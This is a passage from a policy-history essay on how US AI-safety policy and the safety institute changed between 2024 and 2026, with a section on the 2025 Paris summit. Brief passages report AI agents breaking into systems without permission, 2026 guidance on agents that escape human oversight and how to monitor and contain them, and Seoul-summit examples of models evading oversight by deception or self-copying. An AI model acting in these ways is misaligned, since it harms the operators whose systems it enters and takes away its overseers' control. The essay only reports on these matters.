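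Cantwell reported the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) to the full Senate on 18 December 2024, with the amendment included as section 304. The amendment would have given the president seven days to issue a directive through the White House science office. The directive would have prohibited any federal agency rule, policy or guidance on AI that required, recommended, promoted or encouraged any of thirteen ideas.

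Nine of the thirteen concern race and sex in general. They include the ideas that one race or sex is inherently superior, that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist, and that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. They repeat almost word for word a list in Trump's 2020 order on diversity training, so this part of the amendment is older than ChatGPT. The other four are about AI:

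- that AI systems should have an equitable design that prevents disparate impacts on protected groups
- that designers, developers or users of AI should modify input data to prevent such impacts
- that they should assess a system for disparate impact or equity before using it
- that federal agencies should review input data to make sure a system fits their own view of bias or misinformation and does not contradict the government's position.

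A system has a disparate impact when it applies the same rule to everyone but the results are worse for one group. Hiring software, for example, may reject more women even if it has no data on applicants' sex. Much of Biden's fairness agenda consisted of looking for such effects. Section 304 would have barred the Labor Department from even recommending that federal contractors check their hiring software for disparate impact, and NIST would probably have had to rewrite its advice on harmful bias.

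The amendment would have bound only agencies. A company could still have tested its own software for bias, and a chatbot could still have told users that America is racist. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of data science at Brown University, wrote in a tweet quoted by IT Brew that the amendment "guts" Biden's order, the White House's guidance to agencies and any future federal action on AI. That is about right for the order's fairness provisions but exaggerated for the rest of it, because none of the thirteen ideas concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

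The committee left the bill's catastrophic-risk provisions intact. Section 102 directed officials to prioritize tests for autonomous cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to consider AI systems trained on biological data that might help someone create a pandemic. The committee in effect separated catastrophic risk from AI bias by approving federal tests for catastrophic misuse in the same bill that directed agencies to stop promoting fairness assessments.

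The bill's language had narrowed too. The version introduced in April had the institute write guidelines for "safe" development and for ensuring that AI systems did not violate "privacy rights or other rights". The December version replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure", though the institute kept "Safety" in its name. It also dropped the guidelines on rights, and its list of the institute's functions did not mention bias or discrimination. The text does not show who asked for these changes.

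Democrats did not consider the matter settled. A committee spokesperson said that Cantwell had accepted Cruz's amendment "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation", and that she did not want to give him a platform for divisive rhetoric. The amendment may also have been awkward to oppose, because its list included racial superiority and a senator who voted against it would have had to explain why agencies should be free to promote that idea.

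### Cruz's three arguments

Cruz raised three separate objections to the institute in his speech that morning and his other remarks at the session. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* gives the speech in full.

One objection was that the fairness agenda was radical. Cruz complained that NIST had listed misinformation, environmental impacts and the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill would turn Biden's instructions to NIST into law and create "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from the big technology companies. This objection depends on fairness and safety being joined in one agenda. NIST published that list and housed the institute, and Harris had said in London that AI safety should cover the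 full spectrum of harms. Cruz would have had little evidence for the objection if the government had created an institute only to test for bioweapons and housed it elsewhere.

Cruz also argued that existential dangers were "all theoretical", because "we've never actually seen such damage from AI". This objection has nothing to do with fairness, and would have applied more strongly to an institute devoted entirely to catastrophe. It was not a particularly conservative view either. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and then a Meta executive, had mocked the urgency about controlling superhuman AI a couple of months earlier, saying that nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Cruz was right that AI had not caused a catastrophe, but the same argument counts against preparing for any disaster that has not happened before, and evidence from an extinction would come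 too late to be useful. He accepted that cybersecurity weaknesses were worth guarding against now, and these were among the first things that the bill's testbeds would have been used to find.

Cruz spent the most time on regulatory capture. He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products and ask the government to save them from themselves. They then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules, and applaud the new bureaucracy. In his account, large companies can afford to comply with the rules but their smaller competitors cannot, so innovation moves to China. A senior Republican aide made a similar case to Axios before the session, pointing to officials who had worked in the technology industry.

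The support from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft fits the capture argument, although it would also fit companies that wanted one predictable set of federal tests. The bill's content fits less well, because voluntary guidelines do little to keep out competitors, at least until a later law or a large customer makes them compulsory. The capture argument, like disbelief in the danger, does not depend on joining bias and catastrophic risk in one agenda. DeSantis had used it a year earlier while taking the danger more seriously, and people concerned with present harms had been saying for some time that talk of extinction served the big AI companies.

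Still, Cruz benefited from grouping bias with extinction risk, even where his argument did not need it. In one sentence he described a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and even annihilating the human race. Listing these together makes each sound less serious. Conservatives who already thought the worry about bias was a pretext had a reason to suspect the same of the worry about extinction, without considering the case for it. This is probably how the "woke AI" charge did the most harm to catastrophic-risk work in 2024, though its effect is difficult to separate from that of simple disbelief in the risk.

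Cruz supported some rules for technology companies. In the same speech he promoted the Take It Down Act, his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would make it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and would require websites to remove them on request. He called the bill a tailored solution to a real problem, a standard that an institute for studying problems that had not yet appeared was unlikely to meet.

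### How the bill failed

In the weeks after Trump won the November 2024 election, the bill's supporters still thought it could pass. They had a reason to hurry because Trump had promised to repeal the order that led to the institute. According to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Republicans were the most optimistic, and one plan was to attach a version to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

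The plan failed in early December, when Axios reported that negotiators had published the final text of the defence bill with few AI provisions. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had also been discussing a wider AI package, but it did not materialise. Axios attributed the absence of several AI measures to a few Republican hold-outs in the Senate, including Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz said he saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's and the Democrats' approach to regulation.

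Cantwell reported the bill on 18 December. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* records its placement on the Senate's calendar that day as the last action. The Senate never voted on the bill, which expired with that Congress in January, before Cantwell's opportunities to remove section 304 had come.

The bill Cruz blocked in December contained his own ban on federal fairness guidance, so it should have been much more acceptable to him than the one he attacked in July if the fairness agenda had been his main objection. It also addressed his complaint about capture by requiring annual audits of the outside fellows whom agencies used for the bill's work and of who paid them, though the text does not identify who proposed that section. His opposition suggests that deregulation, disbelief or distrust of the companies mattered more to him than fairness did.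 He may also simply have seen no reason to give Democrats a law a few weeks before his own party took control of the Senate.

Even without the fairness provisions, the bills may have remained associated with Biden. Cruz called them an extension of Biden's approach, and Biden's administration had created the institute. Young, the leading Republican sponsor, seems to have thought the name might be part of the trouble. He told Axios that he would reintroduce the bill and was "happy to call it something else". He also said that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to it, which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's speech in July.

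The failure of other measures is also evidence that the "woke AI" charge was not the main reason US AISI's bill failed. Negotiators left two other measures out of the defence bill, one to renew the national quantum research programme and one to authorise a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Quantum research had no fairness agenda for Cruz to attack. A lot of technology legislation failed that December, and US AISI's bill might well have failed under any name.

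Young returned to it more than a year later, when he introduced the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* on 26 February 2026, again with Cantwell, Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper.

### "AI safety" on the list of things to ban

In his column in *The Blaze*, Chau praised Cruz's amendment as a model but went further than the amendment, which had left tests for catastrophic misuse alone. He wrote that Trump's first step should be to ban the "equity, climate, 'algorithmic justice,' and 'AI safety' goals, audits, and nonprofits" tied to Biden's order. In his opening paragraphs, he grouped "hypothetical existential risks" with equity and climate change as unnecessary debates.

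Chau had a specific reason for suspecting US AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models, and it had not disclosed what changes it recommended or whether these affected the models' politics. Chau cited research that had found language models leaning towards the Democratic presidential candidate, and feared that government testers might be tilting them further. He offered no evidence that the institute had done so. But an outsider could not easily rule it out, because the institute's founders had given it a mandate that included discrimination, and its dealings with the companies were partly confidential. A narrower mandate would have made the suspicion less plausible. Chau also wanted the government to publish all the feedback that agencies gave to AI developers. This would have helped outsiders check for political influence, though publishing all the feedback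 from bioweapons tests could itself be dangerous.

In 2025, as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz made the same connection in an official inquiry. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls the Future of Privacy Forum a "woke AI nonprofit". Cruz wanted to know how the group had used federal grants awarded in February 2024 partly to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI". He also objected to its part in a Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination. The announcement linked the bill's "so-called 'safety' standards" to censorship around race and gender. Cruz noted that after Trump ordered agencies to end equity-related grants, the group had retitled its press release about its own grants to remove a mention of Biden's order.

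Cruz treated the group's membership of US AISI's consortium, a body of outside organisations that assisted the institute, as part of the same record. He wrote that the consortium had asked its members to promote "fairness", and that the real aim was a framework for policing speech. By then the word "safety" and a connection with the institute both counted against an organisation. But this group worked on privacy and fairness, and Cruz did not accuse it in his published letter of exaggerating the risk of extinction. He used the phrase "catastrophic events" there once, in quotation marks, for the supposed purpose of state laws against AI bias.

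## What the Trump administration revoked, renamed and kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, together with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda on unrelated subjects. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) gives one set of reasons for all the revocations, none specific to AI. Trump accused the previous administration of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every federal agency. His first example was diversity, equity and inclusion, followed by open borders and climate policy.

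Three days later Trump signed a short replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which gives two reasons: AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". As Fortune (2025) pointed out, the order doesn't identify those policies. It also doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

The complaint about barriers applies more to the catastrophic-risk half of Biden's order than to the fairness half. In a fact sheet issued with the new order, the White House objected to unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies, and little in Biden's order fits that description except the duty to report on the largest models. Trump would therefore have had a reason to end that duty even if Biden had never mentioned equity.

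### What ended at once and what Biden's officials had already finished

The reporting duty ended on Trump's first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never completed the rule, so no regulation remained once the order was revoked. Biden had also used emergency powers to seek reports from American cloud-computing companies about foreign customers who trained large models. That plan lost its basis too, and in March 2025 Trump sent Congress the notice that emergency-powers laws require (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). On the fairness side, the revocation ended the Attorney General's instructions to coordinate civil rights enforcement in cases involving AI.

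Much of the rest was already done. By October 2024 the Biden White House counted more than a hundred completed tasks under the order. Revoking the order didn't withdraw the documents already written under it, so NIST's list of twelve risks from generative AI and the framework for screening DNA orders stayed in circulation.

In his January replacement order, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. This criterion could apply to a rule on bioweapons as easily as to one on hiring software, or to neither.

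In May 2025 Trump signed an order on dangerous biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework, which came from Biden's order. Trump's order also asked for a version that the government could enforce. The deadline passed in August without a new version. The official policy was to strengthen the framework, but the existing version lost much of its practical force.

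Trump had also given the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies operate, 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI. Its replacements, published in April 2025, kept much of the fairness agenda. Agencies still have to test an AI system before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, assess its impact, keep a human involved and offer some way to appeal. OMB dropped the separate instruction to look for unequal effects on different groups and reduce them.

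Later in April, an order that was not about AI did more damage to the fairness agenda. In it, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing civil rights laws on the basis of disparate impact. Most complaints about biased software depend on that theory, since software is rarely designed to discriminate. The laws remained in effect, but federal agencies largely stopped using the part most relevant to algorithms.

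### NIST in 2025: staff, words and a name

US AISI survived the revocation because Biden's order had never mentioned it. But its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and Axios and others reported that month that NIST might dismiss up to about 500 people, with the institute among the offices hit hardest.

The reported cuts targeted probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two in a post and are the easiest federal workers to dismiss. The institute had many of them because it had been founded little more than a year earlier. The NIST office that distributed subsidies for semiconductor factories also had many and faced the same threat, though it had no connection with AI safety. The targeting of probationary employees is enough to explain the danger to the institute without any particular hostility to its work.

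The wording changes in March are better evidence of hostility. Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a new cooperation agreement. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it now asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias. The agreement no longer encouraged work on finding and correcting models' discriminatory behaviour based on sex, race, age or wealth, or work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

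NIST deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in the same edit, as if they were the same thing, which is what the attendee at the March 2024 panel had feared. But the new agreement justified the work on ideological bias with language from Trump's January order about human flourishing and economic competitiveness. This suggests that officials were matching the document to the president's vocabulary, perhaps to protect the consortium. They could have done so without deciding that tests for bioweapons were suspect.

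On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The censorship charge resembles the "woke AI" complaint, and the objection to regulations is an ordinary argument for deregulation. Neither describes the institute very accurately, since it had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

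Lutnick kept the tests most closely tied to catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its mission no longer included bias and discrimination. The word "demonstrable" also excluded the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because nobody could yet demonstrate this happening in a way that threatened large numbers of people. Lutnick's wording met Ted Cruz's 2024 objection that existential dangers were all theoretical, while keeping the catastrophic risks that involve human attackers.

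CAISI also took on work that had little to do with preventing harm. It was to compare American models with those of rival countries, look for "backdoors" in the rivals' systems, and guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing from the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The testing programme did continue, which supports MacKenzie's view, but the priorities shifted as Carvao described. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's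 five focus areas to its outside advisers, and the headings didn't include biological weapons. They were the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The consortium changed last, in May 2026, when NIST renamed it and gave it a new scope. According to NIST, it now concentrates on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on different aspects of measuring and evaluating AI. Members who joined in 2024 to work on testing models could continue under the new scope, but there would be little left to do for those who joined to study discrimination.

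### The AI Action Plan and the "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which the January order had called for, and Trump signed the order against "woke AI" at a summit in Washington. The two documents show what the administration objected to more clearly than the January orders do, because by July it had had six months to review what it had inherited.

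The plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan's stated purpose was to protect free speech and American values. Michigan Public reported the recommendation and the order as parts of one campaign. All three subjects had been on the list that Cruz read out in 2024.

The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate whether the most advanced American models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it did not ask NIST to remove anything about weapons. It also proposed that institutions receiving federal research money buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which was the central idea of Biden's framework. It proposed that the government arrange for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers,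 since a customer turned away by one company could otherwise try another.

The plan also proposed a research programme on AI interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. This is about as close as government policy comes to the technical problem that worried the founders of the field. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it justified funding the research on the grounds that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

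The plan also called for officials to prepare for AI failures that affect critical services. *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 presentation by Mohammad Raunak of NIST and Peter Cihon of CAISI, which is part of NIST, quotes that passage and sketches how officials could do this.

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* is much narrower, applying to large language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate what private companies sell to everyone else. His examples of "woke AI," familiar from the chatbot quarrels of 2023 and 2024, include a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and one that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

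Models sold to the government must meet two principles, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The models must seek the truth, and their developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. It also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat" to reliable AI, a phrase previously used for the risk of human extinction.

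"Ideological bias" in these documents means political slant. A model can have a political slant without discriminating, for example by rejecting more women for jobs, and can discriminate without having a slant. The administration gave up testing for discrimination and asked for tests of slant instead. Both tests use much the same method. Testers ask a model matched questions that differ only in the group or party mentioned, then compare the answers. NIST's staff may therefore have found the switch easier than the change in vocabulary suggests.

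On 11 December 2025, OMB issued instructions for applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also ask sellers for, among other things, an acceptable-use policy, a "model card" describing how the company built and tested the system, and a way for users to report bad answers. OMB did not set a neutrality test with a pass mark. For a large AI company that already provides most of these, compliance is mainly paperwork, though the threat of losing a contract may make some companies more cautious than the rules require.

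CAISI has since taken on a role in federal purchasing. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, under which CAISI helps evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a federal AI service. That description is broad enough to cover checks for political slant as well as security flaws.

### CAISI's work in 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. US AISI had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI had renegotiated these to match its new instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That figure may include work done before US AISI was renamed CAISI.

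Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them, which an attacker could extract by getting past the refusal. The TRAINS Taskforce helps with the work. US AISI founded it in 2024 with specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. CAISI has since expanded it, according to the updated version of NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

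The administration preserved less of the centre's independence and openness. The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website (The Next Web, *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*). In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by Gizmodo. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, questioned the pause (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

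Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), companies may let the government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks determines whether it counts as advanced enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, and that the emphasis had moved from safety to security.

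Biden's order set a published threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, and it made reporting compulsory. Under Trump's order, the threshold is secret and participation is voluntary, but companies that take part hand over the model itself, while Biden asked only for information about it. The new order concentrates on hacking and does not make biological weapons or loss of control a ground for review.

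The NSA, rather than CAISI, is in charge of this system, and both writes the standard and decides which models meet it. NIST has only a consultative role in arranging early access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that this arrangement leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake, and proposed that independent research centres check the standard. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

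The centre lost two directors in the same period. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, held the post for four days in April. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said many believed Burns left because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

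By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed because the whole federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", not because of the centre's record. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes this switch and reports that some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate. "Super intelligence" was once associated with the people most worried about extinction, but federal officials now use it for any AI system.

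Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a worry that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, and a hope that being nearer to the president would bring it influence and money. The centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

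ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but this is an overstatement. After the pause reportedly began, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that appeared in mid-June. In July it joined UK AISI in a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained that the centre no longer published results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had asked it to study. If so, the pause affected research that the administration itself had requested, so it can't have been aimed only at the concerns of Biden's supporters.

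Loss of control returned to federal guidance in October 2026, through cybersecurity. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, offers voluntary advice to companies that train or test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or escape human oversight. Hijacking by an outsider doesn't count. The ten practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, shutting down misbehaving systems, strengthening containment before restarting them and notifying the government.

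Sixteen months earlier Lutnick had confined the centre to demonstrable risks. By October 2026 companies had disclosed cases of AI agents breaking into systems they had no permission to enter, so the guidance did not have to rely on hypothetical risks. In November the centre followed it with a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as a dangerous laboratory procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until February 2027.

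### Was catastrophic-risk work treated as tainted?

If the administration regarded work on catastrophic risk as part of the fairness agenda, one would expect it to have treated the two alike. The table shows what happened to each main provision.

| Provision | Concern | What happened | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company reports on the largest models | Catastrophic risk | Ended January 2025 | General attack on Biden's "radical" practices, then barriers to innovation |
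| Government access to models before release | Catastrophic risk | Kept, then expanded in 2026, always voluntary | National security |
| Screening of DNA orders | Catastrophic risk | Kept in principle, stalled in practice | Need for a version the government can enforce |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Catastrophic risk | Kept and expanded | "Demonstrable risks" |
| Public reports on tested models | Mostly catastrophic risk | Restricted from June 2026 | Putting the new order into effect |
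| Work on loss of control | Catastrophic risk | Left out of CAISI's mission, backed as research in July 2025, covered by guidance in October 2026 | Military reliability, then incidents with agents |
| US AISI | Both | Renamed twice, bias removed from its mission | "Censorship and regulations", then a government-wide change of terms |
| The consortium's fairness work | Fairness | Ended March 2025 | Ideological bias |
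| Diversity, misinformation and climate in NIST's framework | Mostly fairness | Removal recommended July 2025 | Free speech and American values |
| Safeguards on agencies' own AI | Both | Kept in narrower form | Consistency with AI dominance |
| Federal enforcement against disparate impact | Fairness | Largely ended April 2025 | Merit and equal treatment |
| Neutrality of language models that agencies buy | Ideological bias | Added July 2025 | Truth and accuracy |

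Officials stopped or cut back nearly every fairness provision, usually giving a reason that concerned fairness. Most of the catastrophic-risk provisions survived in some form, and when officials weakened one, the reason was usually secrecy or burdens on industry. The main exception is the reporting duty in the first row, which Trump revoked in an order whose opening complaint was about diversity policy.

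The changes in wording are the best evidence for the suspicion that association with work on bias had tainted AI safety. NIST deleted "AI safety" along with "AI fairness", and Lutnick removed "Safety" from the institute's name and accused its earlier standard-setters of censorship. Someone who had built a career on the phrase "AI safety" could reasonably feel that the government had grouped them with its enemies. But a name can change for very weak reasons, as the centre's third name shows, and its testers kept many of the same tasks under all three names.

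Staff losses are harder to attribute to the backlash. The threatened dismissals of February 2025 fell on new employees in several offices. If Khanna's account is right, Burns was removed because of a quarrel with one company, and nobody suggested that he was there to promote equity. The losses still damaged the centre, because a testing body with a small budget and no permanent director will struggle to keep up with companies that release a new model every few months.

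Catastrophic-risk policy lost the most in companies' legal duties, and the fairness explanation looks weakest there. In May 2025 the Commerce Department scrapped another Biden measure, a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of the most powerful models. The rule had no fairness content. The department said it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, much the same complaint the White House had made about Executive Order 14110. Trump's June 2026 order seeking early access to dangerous models did not mention equity either, but it still made compliance voluntary.

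The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. But the administration was unwilling to bind the whole industry to a rule in advance.

The administration's changes harmed testing least. Five leading companies had agreements with CAISI by May 2026, up from the two that US AISI began with. But the public lost access to most of the results. Officials restricted them reportedly because they had started to take the dangers seriously, which is nearly the opposite of treating the work as a progressive cause in disguise.

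Joining the two agendas could still have hurt the reporting duty in the first months. If Biden had put the duty in its own order, Trump's staff would have needed a separate line to revoke it, and someone might have asked what it was for. The fate of the chip rule suggests that they would have revoked it anyway. The history of the DNA framework suggests the opposite, since Trump's officials reviewed it separately and decided they wanted a stronger one. The difference may be that DNA screening burdens a small industry selling to laboratories, while the reporting duty fell on the companies that the administration was counting on to beat China.

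## The Paris summit and Britain's renamed institute

In February 2025, while Trump's advisers were still reviewing Biden's AI policies, two events in Europe convinced many people that governments were giving up on AI safety. World leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about safety. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* presents the two events as connected, with the change of tone in Paris spreading to London within days.

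The dates fit that account better than the details do. France had removed "Safety" from the summit's title well before Trump's election. The main topic to disappear in Paris was catastrophic risk, whereas the British government kept its work on catastrophic risk and dropped its work on bias.

### How France changed the subject

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the second in the series, governments were already calling the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit". The United States, Britain and France were among the 27 countries that, with the European Union, agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds beyond which an AI model's abilities would pose severe risks. The examples they gave of such abilities were helping someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight through deception or self-copying. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI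 risks*, they aimed to develop proposals for discussion ahead of the Paris summit.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, organised the Paris summit and had earlier co-chaired a government commission on AI. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Pouget wrote that the commission had largely dismissed the risks of the most advanced models as hype. The commission also suggested that talk of these risks helped to justify barriers that would leave AI development to the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. DeSantis and Cruz made much the same argument about regulatory capture in the United States, but in France it came from advisers to a centrist president, and the dominant companies were also foreign.

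Bouverot explained the new title in a podcast interview quoted by Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. She thought "safety" tended to focus on the risks and so hold people back. Shortly before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* reported that she had also called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. Safety was still one of the summit's five themes, but the agenda did not mention that an AI system might escape human control. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

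France also had its own AI start-up, Mistral, to protect. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) recounts how France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models. Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to such models. Since then, ChatGPT had appeared and Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that the costs of complying with the Act could kill the company. Kraus points out that Trump's election cannot explain a reversal that came a year before it.

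France is a useful comparison for the American case because French officials gave catastrophic risk a lower priority without needing a campaign against "woke AI" to do so. They doubted the danger, distrusted the largest AI companies and wanted a domestic AI industry. If the same motives were present in Washington, they could have done similar damage to the catastrophic-risk agenda there even without the quarrel over fairness.

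Macron also made the summit much bigger. Britain invited about 100 people from some 30 countries in 2023, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders talked more in private meetings about getting data centres built in their countries than about safety (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

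### A declaration with little about either concern

The declaration was ready before Vance spoke. Transformer's leaked draft is dated 30 January, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the member states' delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* noted that the final text was identical to the leaked draft, apart from details such as the number of countries attending. If American officials pushed to remove some of the language, as reported, the hosts did not agree.

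The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text, titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". It sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without too much concentration in the market
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation on governance.

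The practical results were modest. Some participants launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

The Paris summit's declaration calls for "inclusive" AI but contains little of the fairness agenda disputed in the United States. It does not contain the words "bias", "discrimination" or "race". In the declaration, inclusion mostly means helping poorer countries build and use AI, and diversity means a variety of AI developers and languages. It mentions gender equality once, in a long list of subjects for "global reflection".

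The signatories gave catastrophic risk even less space. They praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds they had promised in Seoul. The only risk they agreed to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which in practice means misinformation. Of the harms they could have chosen, this was probably the most likely to irritate the Trump administration, which regarded government action against misinformation as censorship.

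So the Paris declaration is a poor example of bundling catastrophic risk with fairness, because the hosts had cut most of the material on catastrophic risk before the Americans arrived.

### Vance's speech

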